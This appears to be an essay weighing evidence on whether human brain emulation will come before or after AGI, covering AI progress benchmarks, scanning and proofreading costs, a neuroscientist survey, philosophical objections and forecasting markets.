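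When the index came out in October 2025, the best AI agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and 41.3% for the new Fable 5.2, more than sixteen times the best score thirteen months earlier.

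Better models account for only part of the rise. In the July test, a second agent played a demanding client, opened the finished files and sent back faulty work. Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 per project, while the other models had $50. At the hourly cost that *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates for an early emulation, even $150 would pay for only 7 to 27 seconds.

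AI was also producing new research. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes how AI systems helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about the distribution of prime numbers, in November 2026. A computer verified the proof. Human researchers still chose the problems and suggested the first strategies. Anthropic reports that its new models solved two open problems in black hole physics and took 30 hours to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form software can check.

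Robotics has lagged behind, but *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays Anthropic's examples of Fable 5.2 controlling robots that unscrewed a bottle cap and solved a puzzle cube. Mowshowitz calls Fable 5.2's gain on the Remote Labor Index large and important, though he finds the model no better than Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes.

On 25 November, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to the news site Digg. Legg uses the term for an AI that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people typically can, which is close to what "human-level AI" usually means.

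People who run AI companies have obvious reasons to be optimistic, but their recent record is fairly good. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over the previous eighteen months and found that advances company leaders expected within six months generally took six to eighteen. A similar threefold delay would move Legg's date only to the early 2030s.

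### Whether current methods could stall

Many AI researchers have doubted that scaling up existing approaches would produce AGI. In a survey for a 2025 panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely.

That could be true without delaying AI by much, because companies have done more than make their models bigger. Todd lists pretraining (the first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text), reinforcement learning, extra computing time for each answer, and software that lets models act as agents. All four were still bringing improvements in October 2026. Respondents who thought AGI would require new ideas may be right, but there was little sign in 2026 that progress would stop while researchers looked for them.

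Forecasters have more often underestimated AI progress than overestimated it. Todd found that superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting political events, underestimated recent progress most, and that AI experts underestimated it too. In 2022, AI researchers expected AI to start writing simple Python code only in about 2027. 80,000 Hours judges that it could by 2024 at the latest, and perhaps in 2023.

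Some forecasts have moved later, though. In February 2026 the median forecast for AGI on Metaculus was 2033, two years later than a year before. The Metaculus definition includes general robotic abilities, so an AI could do most office work without meeting it.

The doubters' best evidence comes from that kind of work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. Judges also rejected more than half of Fable 5.2's projects on the Remote Labor Index. Both tests compare AI with trained professionals, and a typical person would also fail most of the index's architecture and animation projects. Even so, a system that proves theorems but can't reliably finish an office task can't yet replace most workers.

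A working emulation of a competent person would have all of that person's abilities at once, without this unevenness. So emulation could still come first if training failed for long enough to give AI some ordinary human ability. Schons's optimistic date for a generic human emulation is the late 2040s, so AI would have to remain below human level for about another twenty years, or almost a century on the neuroscientists' median date of 2125. During a stall that long, AI companies would also look for new ideas, and the brain is an obvious source. They would then have good reason to fund the research that Bostrom expected to produce neuromorphic AI before it produced an emulation.

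## The case that advanced AI will itself bring emulation

Even if AI arrives first, emulation might follow soon afterwards. Much of what delays emulation is skilled work: tracing neurons, correcting the tracings, designing experiments and fitting models to the results. AI that could do most human research could do all of this, and its owners could run as many copies as they could afford. People who hold this view expect AI to come first and ask how long emulation would take after that. Published estimates range from about six months to well over five years.

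The most detailed schedule is in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a LessWrong memo by the user djbinder. The ideas and most of the main text are djbinder's, but Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote most of the appendices, which contain many of the calculations.

### A schedule of six months to two years

The schedule starts when AGI arrives and assumes that superintelligent AI, which is far better than people at research, has already made the purely intellectual work quick. Three slower steps remain, and they mostly have to happen in order.

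| Step | Time needed | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Derive the update rules | 3–12 months | Each batch of cultured neurons takes 1–3 months to mature |
| Validate the method on mice | 2–4 months | Each attempt requires a scan, a working model and a comparison with real behaviour |
| Scan a human brain | 2–4 months | Chemical preparation takes weeks, and imaging speed depends on the number of microscopes |
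| Total | 7–20 months | |

djbinder gives about six months as the best case, slightly less than the sum of the shortest times, so some of the steps would have to overlap. That case also requires simulations to replace most experiments, everything to work the first time, and somebody to spend about $10 billion on equipment. djbinder thinks the work could easily take more than a year, and the memo's summary allows for several years. Starting early would barely help. By djbinder's estimate, everything the field achieves in the next ten years would save about two months, because superintelligent AI would soon redo most of it better.

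To derive the slower update rules, researchers would grow neurons from stem cells in plastic plates, give each group a known stimulus, then kill the cells at a chosen moment and record their molecular state. Each measurement therefore captures only one moment. In the best case, one batch provides the data for the rules and a second tests them, which takes three to six months. Three or four batches would take six to twelve months.

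Nobody knows how many measurements researchers would need. djbinder estimates that a million measurements would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion. Scientists worked out the classical rules of synaptic change from a few hundred recordings, but nobody has tried to learn the full update rules for even one type of neuron. Neurons in a dish may also behave differently from neurons in a brain. The estimate of 3–12 months is therefore the least certain part of the schedule.

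Another option is to simulate a synapse's chemistry molecule by molecule. With today's methods, each simulated measurement costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a real one, though it records the whole course of a change. AI could probably speed up simulations more than experiments, because better algorithms would make every simulation cheaper, while neurons would still need months to mature. djbinder expects that researchers would need at least one batch of real neurons to check the results.

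Validation on mice matters because scanning destroys the brain. If researchers scan a person and then discover that they failed to record an important molecule, they can't scan that brain again. Byrnes's example of taste neurons that change chemically for up to eight hours shows how easily they could miss something. Testing on mice lets them find such mistakes before they scan a person, and two to four months allows for one or two attempts. But an emulated mouse that behaves normally for a week might not do so for a year, and tests on mice can't show whether an emulation would preserve a person's beliefs or command of language. A cautious project might try monkeys next, which would lengthen the schedule.

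### How many microscopes a human scan would need

An electron microscope that captures 200 million voxels (three-dimensional pixels) a second, each 10 nanometres wide, would take about 80 years to image a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres. Twenty microscopes would take four years. Nobody has scanned a whole mouse brain, though djbinder writes as though someone had. Schons gives a similar figure, 20 microscopes for about five years, and identifies it as a projection from a 2023 report by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity.

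The human brain is about 2,400 times the size of a mouse's, so scanning a human brain with electron microscopes would take about 190,000 microscope-years, or 240,000 using the Wellcome projection. djbinder estimates that this would cost roughly $100 billion.

Expansion microscopy could reduce this a great deal. Technicians embed preserved tissue in a gel similar to the absorbent material in nappies. When they add water, the gel swells and stretches the tissue to about 20 times its original width. Light microscopes can't normally distinguish details smaller than about 200 nanometres, but a twentyfold expansion makes a 10-nanometre structure 200 nanometres wide. Technicians can also stain the swollen tissue with fluorescent antibodies that attach to particular proteins, which provides some of the chemical information that electron microscopes miss.

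Expansion microscopy is currently slower than electron microscopy. LICONN, the most advanced method for tracing every connection, imaged 0.001 cubic millimetres of tissue in six and a half hours. At that rate, a human brain would take about 900,000 microscope-years. ExA-SPIM collects voxels 56 times as fast, but its resolution is too coarse. djbinder estimates that an optimised system combining LICONN's tissue preparation with ExA-SPIM's speed would take about 16,000 microscope-years (900,000 divided by 56), but nobody has built one yet.

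With that system, scanning a human brain in a year would take 16,000 microscopes, and scanning it in three months, as the schedule requires, would take 64,000. Manufacturers currently make a few hundred comparable research microscopes a year. The microscopes are fairly simple, and factories could build them while other teams worked on the update rules, but laser and camera suppliers would have to expand enormously within months.

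In Forethought's 2026 podcast episode *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, the researcher Damon Binder estimates that an economy of self-replicating machines could double in size about once a year if labour were free. Microscope production would have to double seven or eight times to go from a few hundred to 64,000, which would take seven or eight years at that rate. One industry can grow much faster than the whole economy, because factories that make other things can switch to its products. Still, the six-month schedule looks doubtful unless somebody starts building microscopes before AGI arrives.

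Preparing the tissue would also be a large job. Workers or robots would cut the brain into 1.2 million blocks of one cubic millimetre, then embed, swell and stain each one. Each block needs 1.5 to 2.5 hours of handling, plus long waits for chemical reactions. The appendix describing this process mistakenly gives the width of a one-millimetre block after sixteenfold expansion as 16 centimetres instead of 1.6. This error overstates the volume of gel a thousandfold but doesn't affect the schedule.

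A superintelligent AI might find a better way to scan brains, though djbinder doubts it. Any scanner would have to extract petabytes of data about features 15 nanometres wide from 1,200 cubic centimetres of tissue. Current methods for imaging living brains are either far too coarse or limited to a depth of about a millimetre. X-rays can image preserved tissue without slicing it, but so far only in specks tens of microns wide, and scanning a whole human brain at the current speed would take millions of years. These limits are strong reasons to doubt that anyone will scan a living brain in such detail, but weaker reasons to think that scanning a preserved brain must always take months. djbinder also admits to not looking very hard for alternatives.

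### What AI has already sped up

AI can already do much of the digital work, most clearly proofreading. Zanichelli and colleagues identify proofreading as the biggest cost and the slowest step in mapping connectomes with electron microscopes. They estimate that it costs about $400 per neuron, for 40 hours of work at $10 an hour. At that price, proofreading a human brain's 86 billion neurons would cost about $34 trillion. E11 Bio (2024), a nonprofit that develops brain-mapping tools, drew on the Wellcome report to estimate that imaging a mouse brain would cost about $300 million, and that proofreading it would cost $7–21 billion and take 7 to 15 years.

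*Accelerating Neuron Reconstruction with PATHFINDER* (Januszewski, Templier and colleagues, May 2025) describes an AI system that does much of this work. PATHFINDER divides the images into fragments of neurons and proposes ways to join them. A neural network trained on thousands of human-checked neurons then scores how closely each combined shape resembles a real neuron, and the system rejects implausible ones. PATHFINDER made about a tenth as many errors as the best previous system on axons (the fibres that carry a neuron's outgoing signals) from a piece of mouse cortex.

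The team calculated that people could proofread a whole mouse brain up to 84 times as fast as earlier estimates implied. Schons rounds this to an 80-fold cut in human proofreading, which would reduce the cost for a mouse brain to roughly $90–260 million. The speedup compares two projections, since nobody has proofread a whole mouse brain with or without PATHFINDER.

Even an 80-fold cut in proofreading leaves a lot of work. Schons says PATHFINDER can proofread about 67,200 cubic microns of tissue an hour. If that means an hour of a human proofreader's time, proofreading a mouse brain would take 7.4 million hours, or about 3,700 working years.

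Later work on the same system implies almost the same figure. In *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping*, Januszewski and Rieger (2026) report that training PATHFINDER partly on artificial neuron shapes reduced errors by 4.4%, which they say would save 157 person-years of proofreading on a mouse brain. If proofreading time is proportional to the number of errors, the whole job would otherwise take about 3,600 person-years. For a human brain, either figure implies nearly nine million person-years.

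AI has also helped map fruit fly brains. In *Autoproof* (2025), researchers trained a model on proofreaders' past decisions. With its help, proofreaders could find 90% of the joins between neuron fragments with 20% of the effort. The model also joined 200,000 stray fragments automatically, which saved about four person-years on a kind of map that takes an estimated 50 to 100. But Januszewski and Jain say in *A connectomics milestone* (2026) that people still spend years verifying and labelling the neurons in a fly's brain. The largest finished map, of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, has about 166,000 neurons.

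AI that can do most human research could probably automate the rest of proofreading. Other teams are trying to make the images easier to read. E11 Bio, for example, gives each neuron its own combination of proteins so that neighbouring cells show up in different colours. Missing slices of tissue are harder for software to handle, and Zanichelli and colleagues identify such imaging defects as a primary cause of the errors people have to correct.

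AI could also speed up model fitting, in which researchers adjust a model neuron until it responds as a real one does, and it could help them choose the most useful experiment to run next. But someone still has to collect the data from living cells or animals, and better analysis won't shorten the months neurons take to mature or the hours gels take to set.

### Whether the gains would multiply

Schons expects "extraordinary acceleration in some places" but doubts that the gains will multiply across dozens of steps that depend on one another. An 80-fold improvement in proofreading, for example, is extremely useful but doesn't make the other steps faster. If emulation would normally take 25 years and AI made nine-tenths of that work instantaneous, the remaining tenth would still take two and a half years.

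Long chains of steps also give a project many chances to fail. If, for illustration, a process has 30 steps and each has a 95% chance of working the first time, the whole process has only a 21% chance of doing so. A failure in tissue preparation could easily delay the work by weeks. Schons adds that laboratory workers spend years acquiring skills that are hard to put into writing. Robots would have to learn these skills too, and robotics has lagged behind other areas of AI.

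In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that once AI matches human researchers, the world will probably make a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. Their model allows for discoveries getting harder as the easy ones run out, and for some duplicated effort among researchers working at the same time. They calculate that total research effort would have to grow only about 600-fold over the decade, which they raise to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and limited equipment. Even in their conservative scenario, research effort grows ten-million-fold.

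MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that adding AI researchers becomes less useful if laboratories can't keep up. They reply that AI could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human thought on designing the most informative experiments, and that simulations could replace some experiments. They also point out that a few slow fields needn't hold back the average, since the world could make a century's progress through mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology even if medicine made none.

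That last argument doesn't help the case for emulation much, because emulation depends on laboratory work and could be one of the fields that advance slowly. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* uses brain uploading to illustrate that even a correct forecast of economic growth may reveal little about when a specific technology will arrive.

Emulation might still speed up tenfold along with everything else. If AGI arrived today, the wait until Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation would fall from a little over 20 years to about two, or about seven with the full 50 years of possible delay added. The wait until the neuroscientists' median date of 2125 would fall to about ten years. Even with a century of progress in a decade, then, emulation would take longer than djbinder's schedule allows. Emulation within six months would require a speed-up of more than 40-fold on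 Schons's most optimistic date.

Schons and djbinder disagree partly because they have different kinds of AI in mind. Schons considers what recent AI progress might do for today's laboratories, while djbinder assumes superintelligence that can direct thousands of workers or robots. If AI that can do most human jobs arrives several years before AI that can run such a project, emulation will arrive several years later than the schedule suggests. Two to ten years after human-level AI seems more reasonable than six months to two years, provided somebody pays for the work.

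More optimistic forecasts came out before there was much evidence for them. In *AGI Risks & WBE Opportunities @ WBE Workshop 2023*, McIntyre (2023) discussed uploading a human brain within five years. He suggested that transformers, the type of neural network behind chatbots, could learn the structural language of the brain, and that scanning every synapse would take a year and cost less than $100 million. More than three years later, nobody has mapped even a mouse brain, and djbinder estimates that scanning a human brain would cost about $4 billion.

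Forecasters on Metaculus are far more sceptical. In November 2025, the combined forecast of 76 people on the question *Five years after AGI, will human mind uploading have happened?* (will_aldred, 2024) was 1%. Yet forecasters there gave a 65% chance that radical life extension would be widely available five years after AGI, so they don't seem to expect biology to slow everything down. Uploading usually means emulating a specific person, which is harder than emulating a generic brain. Even so, 1% is very low if AI could make uploading possible within a few years, and makes more sense if most forecasters doubt that anyone would choose to do it.

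### Who would want an emulation after AGI

djbinder estimates that each human emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 chips equivalent to the H100, a processor that Nvidia makes for AI data centres. A less efficient simulation would need far more. One of the models that Zanichelli and colleagues analyse updates all 170 trillion synapses 10,000 times a second, which takes 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPS, or at least 200,000 H100s. But neurons in the cortex fire only about one to five times a second, so almost all of those updates change nothing. Updating each synapse only when a signal reaches it would make the simulation 10 to 50 times as fast.

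Memory then becomes the main limit. Storing the state of all the synapses, including the information needed for learning, takes about 3.5 petabytes, or about 44,000 H100 chips at 80 gigabytes each. djbinder's lower estimates assume that modellers can delete many of the weakest synapses without changing the emulation's behaviour, but nobody has shown this for a detailed brain model.

The central estimate is that running an emulation would take 20,000 chips. At $2 per chip per hour, they would cost $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million a year. An emulation might run at up to five times human speed, so doing what a human does in an hour would cost at least $8,000, around 40 times as much as an hour of a senior professional's time. The same chips could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. Cheaper computing would reduce the cost of emulation, but also that of AI.

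Engineers might save money by training a smaller neural network to imitate an emulation. djbinder thinks such a network could imitate the next few seconds of behaviour, but doubts it would capture how someone's beliefs and memories develop over years. Almost no employer would choose an emulation over AI for ordinary work.

A demonstration would be much cheaper. Running an emulation for ten minutes would cost about $7,000, far less than the scan. A single government, company or billionaire could pay for the whole project, and some would have reasons to. Schons hopes that emulations will help scientists study consciousness and run some mental health experiments on a computer first. Others might see emulation as a way to survive death.

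Some AI safety researchers have a more urgent reason to want emulation. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* discusses a proposal by David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, to emulate AI safety researchers and run them faster than biological people. People might also trust a mind that began as a human more than they would trust a language model. But if building the emulations requires advanced AI, they will arrive too late to help make that AI safe. djbinder also warns that small errors in the update rules could leave the emulated person "effectively drunk or insane".

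The safety plan makes more sense if governments halt AI development once AI can help build emulations but before it becomes too dangerous. djbinder gives a 10% chance that emulations would be useful for safety in principle and, if so, a 10% chance that world politics would allow such a halt, for a combined chance of 1%.

Without an urgent use, sponsors might wait for scanning and computing to become cheaper. People hoping to survive through emulation would have a particularly good reason to let others be emulated first, because the scan is fatal and the earliest emulations are the most likely to go wrong.

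## The case that human emulation is decades or a century away

If superhuman AI never arrives, or nobody uses it to emulate brains, human researchers will have to finish the science themselves. The two most thorough recent estimates of when they might succeed come from the 2024 survey of neuroscientists, whose median was 2125, and from Schons, who led the 2025 report on the state of the field and hopes for the late 2040s.

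### The survey of neuroscientists

Between August and October 2024, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues emailed researchers who had published on engrams, the physical traces that memories leave in the brain. They also emailed neuroscientists who had presented work since 2022 at COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. Thirty-three of the 273 engram researchers with working addresses responded (12.1%), as did 279 of the 3,830 COSYNE neuroscientists (7.3%), so the results mostly reflect the views of the COSYNE group.

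Because response rates were so low, people who like the idea of emulation could easily be over-represented. The invitation reduced this risk by mentioning only the neuroscience of memory, and the researchers paid people $20 or $75 for finishing the survey.

The researchers also have an interest in the subject. Kendziorra works at the European Biostasis Foundation in Switzerland ("biostasis" means preserving people in the hope of reviving them later), and McKenzie works at Apex Neuroscience in Oregon. McKenzie and Zeleznikow-Johnston have written together about brain preservation as a bridge to future medicine, and Zeleznikow-Johnston's book on the subject is subtitled *How and Why We Should Abolish Death*. If this interest influenced the questions, it probably encouraged early dates, but the dates for humans were still late.

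Respondents gave the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that somebody would have emulated a *C. elegans* (a worm with about 300 neurons), a mouse and a human. The table gives the median answers.

| Confidence | Worm | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2035 | 2045 | 2075 |
| 50% | 2045 | 2065 | 2125 |
| 90% | 2055 | 2095 | 2200 |

The dates for human emulation are less precise than they look, because respondents had to choose from a list that ran in ten-year steps to 2095 and then offered only 2125, 2150, 2200 and "Never". Anyone whose best guess was 2115 or 2135 had to answer 2125.

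For the questions about preserved brains, the researchers told respondents to assume perfect preservation. They also asked them to disregard the moral and social consequences of emulation. The published wording of the date question sets no conditions on funding or AI, so a respondent who thought emulation would be feasible by 2070, but that nobody would pay for it until 2120, should have answered 2125. It is also unclear how many respondents considered what advanced AI might do for neuroscience. If most of them ignored it, 2125 is a forecast for a world without superhuman AI. Otherwise, respondents were even more pessimistic about the biology than the date suggests.

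The respondents' views on memory help explain their late dates. Of those surveyed, 70.5% agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in the connections between neurons, but a majority also thought that reading out a memory would require knowing the types and locations of at least some individual biomolecules. No existing connectome contains that information. When asked what might be necessary besides a static map of the brain, 46.5% chose recordings of its changing activity.

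Some of the answers are hard to reconcile. In one question, respondents imagined that researchers had a complete map of an animal's brain and detailed recordings from that same animal's cells. The median respondent gave a 62% chance that these would be enough, even in theory, for an emulation that reproduced the animal's long-term memory. With recordings only from other members of the species, the median fell to 40%. Yet the median respondent was 90% confident of a human emulation by 2200. Someone who sees a 38% chance that even data from the same animal would be insufficient shouldn't be 90% sure that anyone will succeed. Some respondents must have applied a looser standard to the dates, expected a route that the other questions left out, or not compared their answers. The dates are better evidence that neuroscientists consider human emulation very distant than of when it will arrive.

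### Schons's dates

Zanichelli and colleagues are more encouraging about the technology, finding substantial progress since 2008 in recording brain activity, mapping brain structure and running models. Recordings now capture about a hundred times as much data, counting both the number of neurons and the sampling speed. But nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once in enough detail to see each neuron fire. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) identifies the shortage of good experimental data, rather than computers or algorithms, as the main barrier.

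Schons gives his own estimates in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (2025) and his later essay. He expects researchers to start with a brain of under a million neurons, probably that of a young zebrafish or a fruit fly, and thinks this could take three to eight years and cost about $100 million. If that works, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the mid-2030s for about $1 billion, and a generic human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions.

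He gives these numbers very wide error bars, and costs could easily be ten times higher. His more conservative estimate in the guide adds 10 to 20 years for the mouse and 20 to 50 for the human, which puts the human emulation between the late 2060s and the late 2090s.

Schons estimates the time between mouse and human emulation by asking how long technology would take to improve a thousandfold, roughly the difference in brain size. If costs halve every two years, as computing costs did for decades under Moore's law, a thousandfold drop takes ten halvings, or about 20 years. If they fall as fast as DNA sequencing costs did, it might take less than ten years. His optimistic dates put human emulation about 13 years after mouse emulation, between these two estimates.

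Cheaper equipment won't solve every problem. Schons thinks that recording every neuron in a living mouse brain is decades away on current trends, and that doing so in a human is centuries away, "if not impossible". Researchers can genetically engineer a mouse so that its neurons glow when they fire, but they can't do this to people or open someone's skull to collect training data.

Schons proposes to get around this by predicting activity from structure. Researchers would record small pieces of brain, map the same pieces, and train an AI model on the pairs until it could predict what unrecorded neurons do from their shape and chemistry. He compares this to Whisper, a program that learned to transcribe speech from 680,000 hours of audio paired with text. Holler and colleagues found in 2021 that the size of a synapse in mouse cortex predicts its strength, which is some evidence that the method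 could work. But a neuron's behaviour depends on much more than the size of its synapses, and Schons accepts that the method "might fail entirely".

His $100 million budget for an insect also has gaps. It includes $75 million for recording and mapping about 50 animals, $10 million for a virtual body and related experiments, and $15 million in reserve. He says a faithful emulation must include the growth and pruning of connections and the chemicals that change how neurons behave. He expects these to need additional experiments, but lists only a question mark and "no guess" for them. So the budget, and probably the estimate of three to eight years, leave out an unknown amount of work on some of the least understood biology.

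In May 2026 the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also put human emulation "a few decades away". The article adds little independent support because it is about the 2025 report, and one of that report's five authors, Anton Arkhipov, works at the institute.

### The price of mapping a human brain

Schons sets a target cost for mapping each neuron, based on what people might be willing to pay for a connectome. If the limit is $1 billion, the target is about $14 per neuron for a mouse, which has 70 million neurons, and a little over one cent for a human, who has 86 billion. Schons rounds these to $10 and $0.01. The targets don't include the cost of building or running an emulation.

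Current prices are far higher. Mapping a neuron costs about $100 in a small animal such as a fruit fly, down from $16,500 per neuron for the first worm connectome in 1986. Mouse neurons are larger and more complicated, and Schons estimates that proofreading alone costs about $1,000 for each. To reach his targets, the price per neuron has to fall from $1,000 by a factor of 100 for the mouse and 100,000 for the human.

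The mouse target may be fairly close. If software takes over nearly all the proofreading, Schons expects the first mouse connectome to cost a few hundred million dollars, or less than $10 per neuron. Scaling up from there, he estimates that the first human connectome would cost about $100 billion, which is more than a dollar per neuron and around a hundred times his target.

The $100 billion is also more than the tens of billions he budgets for the entire human emulation. The two figures are compatible only because the $100 billion is based on today's prices for microscopes and data storage, while he expects the emulation in two decades. His late-2040s budget therefore requires scanning to become several times cheaper, even after the proofreading problem is solved. At ten cents per neuron, a human connectome would cost $8.6 billion, a little less than Schons's figure for the James Webb Space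 Telescope.

Researchers have barely begun to map human brain tissue. The largest piece they have imaged in enough detail to see synapses is about one cubic millimetre, roughly a millionth of a brain. Of the 16,000 or so neurons identified in it, they have fully proofread 104.

There is no sign yet of anyone paying for the rest. The State of Brain Emulation Report puts worldwide funding for basic neuroscience at roughly $0.5 billion a year over the past two decades. A human emulation costing $20 billion would take the equivalent of 40 years of that funding.

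### Why the two human dates differ

Schons's optimistic date for emulating a mouse brain is already about 30 years earlier than the neuroscientists' median. Most of the remaining difference between their forecasts for humans comes from the step from mouse to human, for which Schons allows about 13 years and the median neuroscientist 60.

Different definitions probably explain part of the second step, because the survey asked about something close to a person emulation, while Schons has in mind a generic one. The distinction matters much less for a worm, which has few memories to preserve, yet the median neuroscientist didn't expect a worm emulation until 2045. Schons hopes to have a fish or fly emulation at least a decade earlier. The species aren't quite comparable because, as Schons points out, a wriggling worm is unusually hard to record. Even so, the neuroscientists seem to doubt both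 the basic method and the chances of preserving anyone's personality.

The two forecasts also draw on different people. Schons talked to more than 50 researchers, many of whom build the tools that emulation would need. They know better than most neuroscientists how quickly scanning is improving, but people who think emulation is hopeless rarely spend their careers on it. The survey's respondents didn't have careers staked on emulation, and most probably thought about the dates for only a few minutes. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues found that expertise in modelling neurons made no significant difference to views on recovering memories from preserved brains. Because that is a different question, the finding is only weak evidence that specialists aren't much more optimistic in general.

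The forecasts also depend on funding. Schons assumes generous support at every stage and "no major hiccups", while the survey's respondents had to allow for the possibility that nobody would pay for the work.

Schons's forecast of the late 2040s assumes everything goes well, so it shouldn't be compared with the survey's median date of 2125. The closest match is 2075, the year by which the median respondent saw a 10% chance of a human emulation. That is less than 30 years after Schons's date, and the later end of his conservative range is less than 30 years before 2125. Without help from superhuman AI, the last third of this century seems a more reasonable guess for a generic human emulation than either the late 2040s or 2125, because Schons's optimistic schedule depends on a method that nobody has demonstrated in a mammal, and the neuroscientists were asked about something harder than a generic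 emulation.

### Whether it could prove impossible

Some experts doubt that human emulation will ever happen. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey about computers that might have experiences of their own, some respondents gave this doubt as a reason for expecting other kinds of digital mind first. They pointed to the record of earlier brain simulation projects and to the limits of scanning and computing.

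The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum raises a more fundamental objection in *Everything and More* (2022), arguing that a copy of someone's connectome probably wouldn't reproduce their mind. Neuromodulators such as serotonin and dopamine change how neurons behave without changing which neurons connect. In *C. elegans* they affect every neuron and synapse. Drugs can make a person sleepy, calm or excited while the wiring stays the same. An emulation built from the wiring alone might therefore be sluggish and miserable even if the original person was full of energy.

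Mandelbaum argues that if researchers also copied the brain's chemistry, they would lose the main attraction of emulation, which was that people could copy a manageable set of parts without understanding the whole. Copying finer details also requires collecting more data. If a project has to copy the brain molecule by molecule, he thinks emulation is unfeasible for the foreseeable future and perhaps impossible for any computer.

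He then considers three theories of consciousness. On two of them, a mental state is conscious because of the role it plays: the person has a further thought about it, or it is available to many other processes, such as reasoning and speech. A computer could in principle reproduce both roles. On the third, the biological theory, consciousness depends on the particular electrical and chemical machinery of brains, so an emulation on ordinary computer chips might feel nothing.

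The philosopher Ned Block defends the biological theory partly with an experiment on memory. People glance at twelve letters in three rows. If a cue then indicates which row to report, they can name three or four letters from it, whichever row it is. Without a cue, they can name only three or four of the twelve. Block concludes that they consciously saw all the letters, even though most never became available to report, so being conscious of something can't just mean having it available to report. Mandelbaum claims only that nobody has ruled out the biological theory.

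An emulation without feelings might also be useless, he argues. Wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, so the emulation might have no desires and no reason to do anything. It might not even have beliefs, since many philosophers think a belief is partly defined by how it combines with desires to produce action. Its owners would have a "giant calculator" that they didn't understand and couldn't motivate.

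The argument about chemistry is a good one against copying only the wiring, but most emulation researchers propose copying more than that. The range of detail preferred at the 2008 workshop already extended to ion channels and neurotransmitter concentrations. Zanichelli and colleagues require even a minimal emulation to include several interacting neuromodulator systems. A model can also include chemistry without copying every molecule. Schons estimates that simulating individual molecules would be at least 17 orders of magnitude more demanding than the level of detail he considers faithful. Neuromodulators generally act more slowly and over wider areas than ordinary synaptic signals, so a model might need only their concentration in each small region.

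Mandelbaum is right that the chemistry makes emulation harder. Researchers can track only a small fraction of the hundreds of chemical signals in living brains, and most existing models leave them out. This is a reason to expect emulation later, but it doesn't show that it is impossible.

The argument about motivation is weaker. Mandelbaum grants, for the sake of argument, that every mental event is a physical event. In that case, a chain of physical causes makes a hungry person walk to the kitchen. An emulation that reproduced the chain in enough detail would send the same commands to its virtual legs, whether or not it felt hungry. An emulation that felt nothing could still do a job or help researchers study disease. But it would be worthless to somebody who hoped to survive by becoming one, so the biological theory matters a great deal to them.

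Mandelbaum concludes that people should be seriously sceptical of uploading, but allows that it may be possible. Few of the neuroscientists were as doubtful, with only 10.3% putting the chance of anyone ever achieving a human emulation below 10%. However, their definition of emulation covered behaviour and internal causes and didn't mention consciousness.

### Forecasting sites

Forecasters on Metaculus expect human emulation earlier than the neuroscientists do. In October 2025, the combined estimate of 173 people answering the site's question *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) was November 2073. They may have been assuming help from advanced AI, since the question doesn't exclude it. If so, they don't expect that help to work quickly. In early 2026, the site's median date for AGI was 2033, 40 years before the date for emulation. That gap fits the 1%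 chance that Metaculus forecasters gave, on a question by will_aldred, to mind uploading within five years of AGI. In December 2024, when 49 people had answered that question, the figure was 1.5%, with a displayed range of 0.1% to 30%.

Metaculus forecasters were more hopeful about worms. As of October 2024, 112 forecasters on *By 2030, will C. elegans be uploaded* gave a 30% chance that somebody would upload the worm to the satisfaction of leading computational neuroscientists. In the neuroscientists' survey, conducted at about the same time, the median respondent gave only a 10% chance by 2035.

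In October 2025, the combined forecast of 434 people on Metaculus' *Brain Emulation Produces First Human AI* was a 1% chance that emulation will come first. To count, the emulation must be lasting and sane, and must arrive before any other digital system that matches people in most or all core mental abilities, so the question roughly compares a working emulation with human-level AI. It will resolve as ambiguous if neither exists by 2060, so the 1% leaves out the futures in which emulation has its best chance, where AI stalls for several decades and brain research continues.

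Forecasters also expect the first emulations to be expensive. In June 2026, the median forecast on the Metaculus question *If and when the first whole human brain is successfully emulated* was $5,306 for each hour the emulation experiences, down from $7,620 in October 2025. This is fairly close to djbinder's minimum of $8,000, but only 41 people had answered, and the displayed range ran from about $90 to $236,000.

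The most optimistic forecast comes from a play-money market on the prediction site Manifold, *Human whole brain emulation before 2100?*, which stood at 80% in August 2025. It also has the strictest standard, because more than 75% of philosophers of mind would have to agree that the emulated person's identity had survived. It is hard to see why meeting that standard should be more likely than the neuroscientists' version, which the median respondent gave less than even odds by 2095. Traders have little reason to correct the price in a market that won't pay out for more than 70 years.

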